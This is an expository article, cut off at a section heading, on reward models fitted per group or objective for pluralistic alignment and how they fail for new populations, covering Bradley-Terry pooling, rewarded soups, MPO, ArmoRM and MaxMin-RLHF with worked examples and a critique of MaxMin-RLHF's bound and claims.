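# Reward models for separate groups and objectives in pluralistic alignment, and how they fail with new populations

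## Reward models, groups and what counts as a new population

A reward model is a program that reads a prompt and a response and returns a number that estimates how much people will like the response. AI developers fit reward models to human judgments and then use them to train language models, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers usually fit one reward model to everybody's judgments, but because people disagree about what makes a good answer, some researchers fit several, one for each group of people, subject area or goal. This work is part of pluralistic alignment, the attempt to align AI systems with people whose values differ without reducing those values to one average. Separate reward models cover the people and subjects their builders had data on. How well they serve anybody else depends a good deal on what counts as a new population.

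### From comparisons to a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they show people pairs of responses to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and fit a reward model to those choices. Finally, the language model, now called the policy, generates responses, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes practice on tasks with checkable answers, but it remains the part that deals with style and preference, on which people differ.

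The link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that the chance of preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A gap of zero gives a coin flip, a gap of +2.20 gives 90% for A, and a gap of −2.20 gives 10%. Adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing. The reward model itself is usually a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number, and training minimises the average over all recorded comparisons of

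loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss on a comparison is about 0.11 when the reward model scores the chosen response 2.20 higher than the rejected one, and about 2.30 when it scores the chosen response 2.20 lower.

### What pooling does

Take one prompt with two candidate responses. Eighty percent of annotators prefer A with probability 0.9, and the other 20% prefer A with probability 0.1. Pool their labels without names, and A wins this share of the comparisons:

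0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

The loss is lowest when the gap reproduces this share, which gives ln(0.74 / 0.26), or about +1.05 in favour of A. The majority's gap is about +2.20 and the minority's is about −2.20, so the single fitted gap understates how strongly the majority prefers A and has the wrong sign for the minority. It is also smaller than the average of the two groups' gaps weighted by group size, which is +1.32.

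Policy training then amplifies this imbalance. The usual objective rewards high scores and penalises the policy for drifting from its starting point. Its optimal solution multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the response's reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. If A and B start equally likely and β is 0.1, a reward gap of 1.05 makes the policy produce A more than 99.9% of the time. The fifth of annotators who prefer B would almost never see it.

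With only two responses, some gap always fits the pooled data, but with more than two this is no longer guaranteed. Suppose there is a third response, C, and the majority prefers B to C exactly as much as it prefers A to B, with the minority's preferences again reversed. In a Bradley-Terry model, the gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C, so a pooled model that fits the first two comparisons must predict that A beats C 89% of the time. In the mixed population, A actually beats C 79% of the time. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove more generally that one Bradley-Terry model cannot represent a mixture of several. MaxMin-RLHF, which learns one reward model per hidden group, also starts from an impossibility theorem for a single reward model.

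Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that pooled training ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the average probability that it beats the alternatives. They treat the annotator's identity as "hidden context", which shapes the labels but is not given to the reward model. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out, which slightly benefits most users but greatly harms a few. Suppose that 80% of users prefer to skip the grant with probability 0.7 and 20% want it with probability 0.99. The pooled reward gap is then +0.25 in favour of skipping it, but the average of the users' actual reward gaps is −0.24, which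 favours including it.

The Borda ranking also depends on which other responses are in the dataset. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally large types of user, where raising the share of a third response from 2% to 4% reverses the ranking of the other two, even with unlimited data.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can, in general, recover the average reward from anonymous comparisons. The reason is that infinitely many different mixtures of people produce the same pooled percentages, as Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*. A 74% share for A could come from the divided population above, or from one in which everybody mildly prefers A.

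Pooling preferences can still be useful. Borda count gives less weight to extreme preferences than an average does, and Siththaranjan and colleagues note that catering to whoever holds the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Shirali and colleagues note that a single policy may be better where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined the individual labels behind two public datasets and found that annotators diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. More than three quarters of the disagreements involved things like length, complexity or a prompt open to two readings, while a minority involved mistakes in the responses. Yet standard reward models scored the split pairs about as decisively as the pairs on which annotators agreed, even after training on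 every individual label. These figures don't measure disagreement between groups, since a preference for short answers, for example, need not follow nationality, age or any other trait used to divide people.

### Three ways of dividing the work

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three goals for pluralistic alignment. An Overton-pluralistic model lays out the whole range of reasonable answers, a steerable one answers faithfully from whichever perspective it is asked to take, and a distributional one gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) argues that any claim of pluralistic alignment must also name the people who define success, because overall agreement can hide large errors. If 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large second group choose an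 option, a model that swaps the two groups' percentages still gets the overall 50% right.

Separate reward models suit steering most naturally, where a system finds out whose preferences apply and then uses the matching reward model. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) lists three ways researchers divide reward models.

One approach divides annotators into groups and gives each group its own reward function. The builders can define the groups in advance (by country, say) or let an algorithm find them in the labels. Halpern and colleagues object that demographic traits explain only part of the variation, that annotators who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and that very narrow groups leave too little data for training.

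Dividing reward models by domain gives each subject area its own model, on the view that the qualities of a good poem have little to do with those of a good legal summary.

Dividing reward models by objective separates qualities that the same person might want at once. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a dataset in which annotators judged half the pairs of answers for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. The model trained on the helpfulness half scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on the harmlessness half and 25.1% for the model trained on both. But the harmlessness model was no better than chance at telling which of two ordinary answers was more helpful.

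In all three divisions, the builders fix the set of reward models in advance. Sun and colleagues argue that the builders typically have to train a new model or retrain the old ones when data comes from people or domains those models don't cover.

### Kinds of novelty

A population can be new in several ways, which have very different requirements. For example, a hospital might train a reward model on comparisons made by its nurses and doctors.

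- A new prompt from a known person: a nurse who compared answers about wound care asks about a different dressing.
- A new person from a known group: another nurse joins, with the usual spread of nurses' tastes.
- Changed shares of known groups: nurses gave 20% of the comparisons but make up 70% of the users.
- A new group whose preferences are a mix of known ones: paramedics weigh answers about halfway between nurses and doctors.
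- A new group outside any such mix: chaplains care most about a tone to which neither nurses nor doctors gave any weight.
- A known person who has changed: a nurse becomes a ward manager and now wants the figures first.
- A new domain: everyone compared discharge letters, and the hospital now wants insurance appeals.

An unseen user is a person whose comparisons were not in the training data. A new population is a set of people whose preferences follow a different distribution from those of the people in the training data. The new nurse is only an unseen user. The chaplains are a new population, and so, to a lesser degree, is a user base in which the share of nurses has gone from 20% to 70%.

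Machine learning had a version of this distinction before language models made it pressing. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets for testing models under changed conditions, describes data as a weighted mixture of sources. In a subpopulation shift, the test sources all appear in training and only their weights change. In domain generalization, none of the test sources appear in training. The paper also allows for cases in between, such as a source that appears in training but very rarely. Shifts don't always lower accuracy. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues chose the ten datasets because accuracy dropped, but they also list others where it did not, including one on Yelp reviews by different users and in different years.

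A change in group sizes is easy to confuse with mixed preferences within individuals, because both can produce the same share for a response. If the two camps judging responses A and B become equally large, A's share falls to 50%, but every individual still has a strong view. If a new group arrives whose members each sit exactly halfway between the camps, their reward gap is zero and A's share is again 50%, but these people are indifferent. Reweighting the two old reward models by headcount describes the first population correctly and gets every member of the second wrong. Modeling the second requires blending reward functions within each person. PAL does this by describing a new person as a mix of learned prototypes, though such mixing cannot reach beyond the prototypes' convex hull.

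Methods described as robust to preference shift may cover fewer of the listed cases than the phrase suggests. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) trains the policy for the worst case within a set distance of the training data. This guards against simultaneous changes in the shares of the groups, the prompts each group sends, and the preferences within each group. But the list of groups stays fixed, so the method would cover chaplains only to the extent that they resemble nurses or doctors with slightly different prompts or preferences.

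It is hard to tell whether a person's values have changed, because people answer inconsistently even when their values stay the same. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone who prefers A with probability 0.9 will give the same answer on two occasions only 82% of the time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes an experiment in which ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days. They picked the same side in 73.9% of the cases where they had first called one response much better, and in 58.6% of those where they had called it slightly better. These figures are rough because the sample was so small, but a few reversals are weak evidence that a person's values have changed. Timing also matters. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) reviews psychological research in which judgments made on the spot differ systematically from those people make after reflection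 or after living with the result.

### Why a random split tests only new people from known groups

Researchers usually test a method on unseen users by setting aside a random part of one annotator pool and training on the rest. Much of this work uses PRISM, a dataset in which about 1,500 people from 75 countries rated their own conversations with language models. *PEBS* (2026) trains on 1,113 of these people and tests on 278. A pooled reward model picks the preferred response in 64.00% of the test pairs. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) splits PRISM's users within each country, with 85% for training and 15% for testing, so the test users come from countries that are also in the training data.

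Apart from chance differences, random assignment puts the same groups on both sides of the split in the same shares, and dividing within countries makes the match closer. The split therefore can't test what happens when shares change or a new group arrives. It also preserves any imbalance in the pool. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) reports that white participants from the United States and Britain are the dominant group in PRISM, and that white Americans are the dominant group in Community Alignment, another widely used dataset. In the worked example, a model that always favours A scores 74% on randomly chosen held-out annotators. That is the weighted average of 90% for the majority and 10% for the minority, so the model would score 10% in a place where everyone resembled the minority.

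*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) splits its data into four parts: a training set, a set with the same users and new prompts, a set with new users and the same prompts, and a test set where both are new. This separates failures on new prompts from failures on new users, but the new users still come from the same pool as the training users.

Testing on a new population requires removing a whole group's data before any training starts, including the training of any components the separate reward models share. Wu and Bodhwani note that holding out questions, groups, combinations of attributes or later time periods tests different abilities, and that success on one does not imply success on another. Even a held-out country may be an easy case if its people's preferences are a blend of those in the remaining countries. Whether a population is new depends on its preferences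 rather than its country label, so a convincing test would also have to measure how far the held-out group's preferences lie from anything the existing reward models can express.

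## One reward model per objective

The oldest systems with several reward models use one for each objective. The designer lists the qualities a good answer should have, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and fits a reward model to each. To serve new users, the designer only has to change the weights on these qualities, provided the list covers everything those users care about.

### From separate scores to specialist models

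DeepMind's Sparrow, a research chatbot from 2022, had one reward model that predicted which answer people would prefer and another that predicted whether an answer broke a rule, such as the ban on threatening statements. Training used the sum of the two scores, according to *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023). Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, had separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Its training used only the safety score for prompts marked as risky and for answers that scored low on safety, and only the helpfulness score otherwise. Another project from that period put different weights on relevance, factuality and completeness so that its developers could choose how long and detailed the answers were.

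The Chinese company DeepSeek divides the work by subject instead. Its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training specialist models for separate domains, each with its own prompts and reward signals. A single model then learns from the specialists through on-policy distillation, in which it writes its own answers and training moves its word-by-word probabilities towards those of the specialists. This step replaces a round of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks in DeepSeek's earlier pipeline. Users of the finished model cannot adjust how much weight each specialist gets.

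*RM-OPD* (2026) applies the same technique to reward models, merging separate teachers for mathematics, code and safety into one model. Its safety instructions count refusing a harmless request as a failure, which a 2022 system would have left to the helpfulness score.

### The weighted sum

Suppose there are K reward models, r₁ to r_K. The standard method gives each one a weight λ, where the weights are not negative and sum to one, and trains the policy π to maximise

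average of [λ₁r₁(x, y) + … + λ_K r_K(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is the policy's response and π_ref is the starting model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's response probabilities have moved from the starting model's. The best policy has the same form as it does for a single reward r, but with the weighted total in place of r.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers that start out equally likely. Answer A is detailed and scores 2 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness. Answer B is more cautious and scores 1 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness. With weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, A's total is 1.6 and B's is 1.2, so with β at 1 the best policy gives A 60% of the time. With equal weights, the totals are 1.0 and 1.5, and the best policy gives A only 38% of the time.

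The weights are set before training, which then optimizes the policy for the weighted total. The finished network has no setting for adjusting helpfulness and harmlessness separately, so a different balance requires another training run. Covering every set of weights that sum to 1, in steps of 0.1, takes 11 runs for two objectives, 66 for three and 1,001 for five.

### Averaging or multiplying finished policies

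Rame and colleagues avoid most of these runs by averaging networks. They copy one instruction-tuned model K times and train each copy on a single reward. To serve a person with weights λ₁ to λ_K, they average the copies' parameters (the numbers inside the network) position by position:

θ = λ₁θ₁ + … + λ_K θ_K

The result, a "rewarded soup", is one network of ordinary size. If a person's weights are known, they can go directly into the formula. Otherwise, Rame and colleagues make several blends, test each on sample prompts and keep the one that scores best on that person's reward.

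Averaging the parameters of networks trained from scratch doesn't generally work, but here the copies share a starting point and stay close to it. The method assumes that, on every reward, a blend scores at least the weighted average of the separate copies' scores. Rame and colleagues prove that this approximately holds in a simplified case with quadratic rewards, but otherwise the evidence is experimental.

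In one experiment they trained one copy of LLaMA-7B, a small language model, to write complete summaries and another to write factual ones. They compared blends of the two with models trained separately for each weighting of the goals, measuring the area between each method's set of trade-offs and an ideal point (smaller is better). The blends scored 0.367 against 0.340 for separate training on news articles, and 1.176 against 1.186 on Reddit posts, so two training runs did about as well as many. A further test blended four chatbots, but all four reward models judged whether an answer was adequate, so it was a weak test of conflicting goals. The goals conflicted more clearly in a test on locating objects in images, where training on small objects made the model worse at large ones. An equal blend of the specialists for small, medium and large objects only matched the starting model's performance.

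Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, combine the policies' probabilities rather than their parameters. If policy k is optimal for reward k alone, it equals the starting model multiplied by e^(r_k/β) and rescaled. Raise each policy's probabilities to the power of its weight and multiply them together. Because the weights sum to one, the starting model appears in the product exactly once, and the rewards in the exponent add up to the weighted sum:

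π(y | x) ∝ π₁(y | x)^λ₁ × … × π_K(y | x)^λ_K

In the example, the helpfulness policy gives answer A 73% of the time and the harmlessness policy gives it 12% of the time. Combining them with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 gives 60%, the same as training on the weighted sum of the rewards. This match is exact only if the specialists share a starting model and a value of β. The formula applies to whole responses, so a system that multiplies probabilities one token at a time only approximates it.

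Shi and colleagues had already published this rule for fixed weights in 2024, as Xiong and Singh note in *Projection Optimization* (2025). MPO adds a way to find weights when nobody has supplied any. Like MaxMin-RLHF, it tries to raise the lowest of the K scores. It first shifts each reward so that a reward model with generally low scores doesn't dominate. The goal is then equivalent to finding the policy with the smallest KL divergence from its farthest specialist. The search starts from equal weights and repeatedly moves weight towards the specialists that assign the lowest probability to the current blend's responses. It adjusts only the K weights and doesn't train a network.

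Wang, Gui and colleagues first tried this on film reviews that had to be both positive and short. Their search gave positive sentiment a weight of 0.386, which did better on the worst-case objective than six evenly spaced alternatives. In a larger test, they split a dataset of assistant conversations into three parts and trained three copies of Qwen 2.5-7B, another small model, with one copy trained to be helpful, one to be harmless and one to be humorous. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compared each method's answers with the starting model's. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won, excluding ties.

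| β | Method | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Rewarded soup | 44.8 | 59.4 | 56.4 | 44.8 |
| 0.1 | MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6 | 56.1 | 51.4 | 44.6 |
| 0.1 | MPO | 46.3 | 53.1 | 54.1 | 46.3 |
| 0.5 | Rewarded soup | 51.9 | 53.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 0.5 | MaxMin-RLHF | 46.1 | 53.8 | 54.8 | 46.1 |
| 0.5 | MPO | 54.9 | 53.1 | 57.1 | 53.1 |

MPO had the highest minimum at both settings. At the lower penalty, though, its answers were less helpful than the starting model's more than half the time, and the soup did better on the other two goals. The soup used equal weights while MPO used optimised ones, so the comparison doesn't show whether multiplying probabilities is better than averaging parameters.

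At the lower penalty, the search also reduced the humour policy's weight to about zero. Wang, Gui and colleagues attribute this to the harmlessness policy already scoring well on the humour reward. But the GPT judges rated that policy funnier than the starting model in only 46.3% of comparisons, so the reward model's humour scores don't seem to match the judges' ratings.

MPO also has to keep every specialist in memory, whereas a soup is a single network.

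### Weights that depend on the prompt

The same weighting of objectives may not suit every prompt. Safety, for example, matters much more in a question about poisons than in one about algebra. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong et al., 2024) introduces ArmoRM, a reward model that sets the weights separately for each prompt.

ArmoRM starts from an existing reward model based on Llama-3 8B. Wang, Xiong and colleagues froze that network and added a layer that predicts 19 ratings, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. They fitted the layer to numerical ratings from eight datasets. Most of the ratings rose with verbosity, so they subtracted just enough of the verbosity score from each one to remove the correlation. A small gating network maps the prompt to 19 non-negative weights that sum to one, and the final reward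 is the weighted sum of the adjusted ratings. They trained the gating network on ten datasets of pairwise comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry loss and keeping everything else frozen.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two responses. The reward model that ArmoRM started from scored 83.6. Most of the gain came from reasoning and the harder chat questions, while ArmoRM's score on ordinary chat fell slightly. ArmoRM was also trained on additional ratings and comparisons, so the improvement can't be attributed to the gate alone.

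The gate sets the weights from the prompt alone, so two people who ask the same question get the same weights, even if one wants frankness and the other wants caution. The gate also learns from pooled comparisons, so its choice of weights has the same problem as a single reward model. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for inspecting reward models, points out that no single direction inside the network represents ArmoRM's overall preference, because the mixture changes with the prompt. Training a separate gate for each group would take little compute, since the gate is small enough to train on one graphics card. But each gate would still be weighting the same 19 ratings, a restriction that LoRe loosens by learning its component rewards from data.

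### Groups that weigh the same goals differently

A weighted sum lets a high score on one objective make up for a very low score on another. Suppose one policy averages 4 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, while another averages 1.5 for both. With equal weights the first wins, by 2 to 1.5. Xiong and Singh, at Carnegie Mellon University, replace the sum with a power mean, which applies to scores that aren't negative:

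(λ₁r₁^p + … + λ_K r_K^p)^(1/p), with p no greater than 1

At p = 1 this is the ordinary weighted sum. At p = 0.5 the lopsided policy's score drops to 1, while the even policy's stays at 1.5. As p goes to minus infinity, only the lowest score counts.

Each group has its own weights, its own p and a threshold that the power mean must reach. Together these define a target region, the set of average scores that would satisfy the group. Xiong and Singh look for a policy whose scores, after the KL penalty, fall in the overlap of all the groups' regions or as close to it as possible. When the groups' demands are incompatible, a second version minimises a weighted combination of the distances to each region.

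The product rule no longer works for a power mean, because the rewards don't add up in the exponent. Shapira, Xiong and Singh explain in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, a summary of the Carnegie Mellon work, that developers could train on the power mean directly but would have to retrain whenever a weight or exponent changed. The projection method replaces the problem with a series of weighted-sum problems. In each round, it estimates the current policy's average scores, finds the nearest point in the target region and turns the direction towards that point into new weights. If the policy falls short mainly on harmlessness, harmlessness gets most of the weight. The product rule then supplies the next policy without further training. Xiong and Singh's experiments used seven rounds and estimated the scores from 100 samples.

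They tested two-group problems with policies based on Llama 2 7B, and the projection method came closer to the target than a variant of max-min training in seven of ten weightings. The groups were pairs of formulas rather than actual people. The five weightings that combined harmlessness with helpfulness involved no real conflict, because the second group's target required only that neither score be negative, which the first group's target already required. The results for these five are therefore almost identical to those for the first group alone. In the other five, which combined harmlessness with humour, the projection method came closer in three.

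Xiong and Singh also propose a way to learn how much weight a group gives each objective. Members compare two responses and name the objective on which the responses differ most. Objectives that members name often, after accounting for the size of the differences, receive more weight. A new group could set its weights this way without a new reward model, as long as it chose from the listed objectives.

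### Goals missing from the list

Suppose the hospital's chaplains care about tone, but the hospital has reward models only for helpfulness and harmlessness. Two replies to a grieving family, one gentle and one brisk, get the same scores from both reward models. Their combined scores are then equal under any set of weights or any power mean, so the optimal policy has the same odds of giving the gentle reply rather than the brisk one as the starting model did.

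A quality can also get worse when it is left off the list of objectives. Wang, Gui and colleagues removed each of their three specialists in turn and measured rewards in standard deviations above or below the starting model's average. Without the humour specialist, the combined policy's humour score fell from +0.19 to −0.10, while its helpfulness score rose from +0.05 to +0.18. Removing the helpfulness or harmlessness specialist also pushed that quality below the starting model's level.

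An unlisted goal may still benefit if it resembles a listed one. Rame and colleagues guarantee an optimal blend for a person only if that person's reward is a weighted sum of the listed rewards and their hypothesis about blending holds. In their image-captioning tests, however, blends also improved some quality measures that were not weighted sums of the training rewards.

An objective may also mean different things to different groups. Xiong and Singh assume that all groups share one reward function for each objective and differ only in how they combine the scores. But two groups can both care about harmlessness and disagree about which answers are harmful, and changing the weight on harmlessness won't resolve that disagreement. Non-negative weights also can't represent a group that prefers lower scores on one of the objectives.

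*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured how well reward models transfer between datasets that supposedly cover the same goal, using three datasets for helpfulness and three for harmlessness. A reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B and trained on HelpSteer3 picked the preferred answer in 79.34% of held-out HelpSteer3 pairs, but in only 60.98% of pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data, where guessing would give 50%. The same base model trained on the Anthropic data scored 72.64% on the Anthropic pairs.

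Across all 24 transfers, which used two model families, reward models trained on another dataset scored on average 5.22 points lower than those trained on the target dataset. The average drop was about 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness. Some transfers improved scores. On the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, models trained on RAIL, another safety dataset, scored about 7 points higher than models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself.

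These figures don't isolate the effect of a new population, because the datasets differ in their prompts, response styles and labelling rules as well as in who did the labelling. Preferred answers average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic's helpfulness data, and UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4 rather than people. Still, these figures show that a reward model trained to score helpfulness on one dataset can be a poor guide to which answers are labelled helpful in another. Le and colleagues also tried keeping a reward model's internal representations close to those of the original language model. For models trained on labels from a weaker model, this reduced the average shortfall from 6.37 to 5.45 points. Most of the remaining shortfall occurs even with the datasets' own labels.

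To serve the chaplains, the hospital would have to collect comparisons about tone, fit a reward model to them and train another specialist policy. With MPO, it would also have to search for the weights again. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a possible shortcut for safety goals. Its reward model takes safety rules written in ordinary language as input when it scores a response, and it was trained on examples in which the rules varied in strictness. According to the paper, it generalises to unseen rules without new human labels. A group that can put its safety standard into words might therefore need no new comparisons or reward model, but a policy already trained under the old rules would still need training on the new scores.

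## MaxMin-RLHF, which learns one reward model per hidden group

MaxMin-RLHF, a method from 2024, sorts annotators into groups by the choices they make, fits a reward model to each group, and trains one policy to raise the reward of whichever group is worst off. Unlike a weighted sum of objectives, it doesn't depend on a designer listing the right objectives. Many later papers extend it or use it as a baseline. But it protects only the groups it found during training, which is a serious limitation when a new population arrives.

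### A theorem against pooling

MaxMin-RLHF rests on a proof that a single reward model must misrepresent some group. The proof measures how far apart two groups are by their total variation distance:

TV(p₁, p₂) = ½ Σ |p₁(z) − p₂(z)|, summed over the possible outcomes z of a comparison

For one pair of responses, this distance is the difference between the two groups' chances of choosing A. In the earlier example of a divided population, the majority chose A 90% of the time and the minority 10%, so the distance is 0.8. The pooled rate of 74% is 0.16 from the majority's rate and 0.64 from the minority's. With two groups, the pooled rate's distance from one group's rate is the distance between the groups multiplied by the other group's share of the population (0.8 × 0.8 for the minority).

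Lemma 1 extends this to more groups and to the reward model's parameters. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and response, and that the data is unlimited. Let φ* be the pooled model's weights, φ_u the correct weights for group u, and η(u) that group's share of the data. Then

‖φ* − φ_u‖ ≥ ε(1 − η(u)) / 4D

where D is an upper limit on the size of the features. The quantity ε is how much farther group u stands from some reference group than any other group does. Because the lemma assumes unlimited data, collecting more labels from the same mix of people won't close the gap.

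Theorem 1 carries this over to the policy. It concerns the alignment gap, which is how much worse the pooled policy does on group u's own objective than the best policy for that group would. The paper's appendix ends with this bound:

alignment gap ≥ λ ε(1 − η(u)) / (64 L β² D²)

Here β is the strength of the KL penalty, λ is larger when the features are all easy to tell apart in the data, and L is larger when the policy gives some responses a very low probability. Other things equal, the guaranteed gap grows as the group's preferences differ more from everyone else's, as its share of the data shrinks, and as the penalty weakens.

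The proof doesn't support a bound this large. The line before the bound contains the squared distance ‖φ* − φ_u‖², so substituting Lemma 1 should give ε²(1 − η(u))², but the appendix squares only the 4D. Both ε and 1 − η(u) are at most 1, so omitting their squares inflates the bound. With ε at 0.8 and a minority share of 20%, the printed factor ε(1 − η(u)) is 0.64, and the correct one is 0.41. If ε is 0.1 instead, the printed factor is more than twelve times too large. L is missing a square for a similar reason. The derivation also drops a normalising term, so a constant added to every reward counts as misalignment, even though such a constant doesn't change any policy.

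These slips affect the size of the bound more than the conclusion, which the two-camp example supports on its own. The theorem also doesn't guarantee any gap when ε is zero. If three groups each differ from the other two by the same amount, no group is farther out than the rest, so ε is zero even though one reward model can't fit all three.

### Sorting people into groups

The algorithm isn't told who belongs to which group. It does need to know which comparisons came from the same person, and its users must choose the number of groups in advance. It starts with one reward model per group and repeats two steps, a version of the statistical method called expectation-maximisation (EM):

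1. For each person and each reward model, multiply together the probabilities that the model gives to the responses the person chose. Assign the person to the model with the highest product.
2. Refit each reward model to the comparisons of the people assigned to it, using the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

The loop ends when the results stop changing. Suppose somebody has made three choices. The first reward model gives those choices probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, for a product of 0.216, while the second gives 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, for a product of 0.18. Because the first product is larger, all three comparisons go to the first group. A softer version of EM would split them about 55 to 45, but MaxMin-RLHF assigns each person entirely to one group, even when the products are close.

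Knowing who made each choice provides information missing from the anonymous comparisons that Shirali and colleagues studied. With only one answer per person, the divided population looks identical to one where everybody chooses A with probability 0.74. But if each person judges the same pair twice, people repeat their answer 82% of the time in the divided population, compared with 62% in the other.

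### Raising the lowest reward

Once it has a reward model r_u for each group, MaxMin-RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises

min over groups u of [average r_u under π] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

At each step, the algorithm computes every group's average reward under the current policy and picks the group with the lowest. It then updates the policy to increase that group's reward using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

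In the two-camp example, with rewards centred on zero, the majority gives A +1.1 and B −1.1, and the minority does the reverse. A policy that produces A with probability p gives the majority an average reward of 1.1(2p − 1) and the minority the negative of that. The lower of the two averages is highest when p is 0.5, so the policy produces each answer half the time, whereas the pooled policy almost always produced A. The result would be the same if the minority were 1% of the population. Somebody who thinks a society should be judged by its worst-off members may welcome this, but 99 people would get the answer they like less half the time for the sake of one. The rule looks more attractive when a compromise exists. If both groups gave a third answer a reward of 0.5, the policy would mostly produce that answer.

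MaxMin-RLHF finds the group with the lowest reward by comparing scores from different reward models, but the preference comparisons used to train those models don't fix the zero point of each scale. If a policy averages 1.0 on one group's model and 0.4 on another's, the second group seems worse off. Adding 1 to every score from the second model would fit that group's choices equally well, but then the first group would seem worse off. MPO shifts its rewards before comparing them, while the published MaxMin-RLHF algorithm has no such step.

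Max-min is also the extreme case of a family of power-mean objectives. Xiong and Singh prove that their method for this family comes close to the best achievable minimum if the exponent p goes to minus infinity and the target threshold is set near that minimum.

### The original experiments

The first experiment used GPT-2, a small, early language model, to write film reviews. Of the simulated annotators, 80% preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. A policy trained on a single reward model wrote positive but long reviews, while the policy trained with MaxMin-RLHF wrote reviews that were both positive and short. This was an easy test, because a single review can satisfy both groups.

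The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open chatbot, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators. It had three pairs of groups with opposing instructions. In the first pair, one group wanted answers that an elementary school student could follow and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could. The second pair set concise answers against informative ones, and the third set friendly, funny answers against unfriendly ones. Each group had 40 simulated users, 30 for training and 10 for testing. The clustering loop, set to find two groups, had correctly sorted all 60 training users in each pair after its fourth round.

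The developers then showed how imbalance affects a single reward model, using the two groups that disagreed about difficulty. With equal numbers from both groups, the model picked the response preferred by the "minority" (only a label in this case) 70.4% of the time. This fell to 48.8% at a ratio of 2 to 1, slightly worse than guessing, and to 42.0% at 10 to 1. Most of the drop therefore came from a fairly mild imbalance. Accuracy for the majority rose from 66.8% with equal groups to 71.6% at 10 to 1.

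The paper's overall accuracy, which weights both groups equally, falls from 68.6% to 56.8%. Weighted by the 10-to-1 mix in the training data, it would be 68.9%, slightly higher than with balanced groups. A developer who tested on a random sample of annotators would therefore not notice the drop.

GPT-4 tested the policies by comparing their answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts. The table gives win rates in per cent. In each pair of columns, the second group shrinks as the ratio rises.

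| Training | Simple | Expert | Concise | Informative | Friendly | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.50 | 60.00 | 54.50 | 56.00 | 57.78 | 55.56 |
| Single reward, 1:1 | 56.00 | 51.97 | 53.73 | 54.00 | 55.85 | 52.62 |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 57.78 | 44.00 | 55.55 | 51.72 | 55.56 | 48.89 |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 54.81 | 48.00 | 52.14 | 49.40 | 58.06 | 46.67 |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.11 | 45.08 | 53.96 | 45.98 | 56.00 | 45.00 |

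The paper claims an improvement of over 33% for minority groups. This matches the relative rise from 45.08 to 60.00 in the "expert" column, the largest of the three. But the single reward model in that comparison was trained on data from ten majority users for every minority user, while MaxMin-RLHF was trained on equal numbers. The 1:1 row is the fair baseline. Compared with that row, the relative gain in the "expert" column is 15%, and the average gain across all six columns is about 2.9 percentage points.

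With 50 prompts, the standard error on a win rate near 55% is about 7 points. MaxMin-RLHF beats the 1:1 model in all six columns, which is some evidence of a benefit, but its size is very uncertain. Since the training groups were equal in size, this experiment can't show how well MaxMin-RLHF works for a small minority.

### When the minority is small

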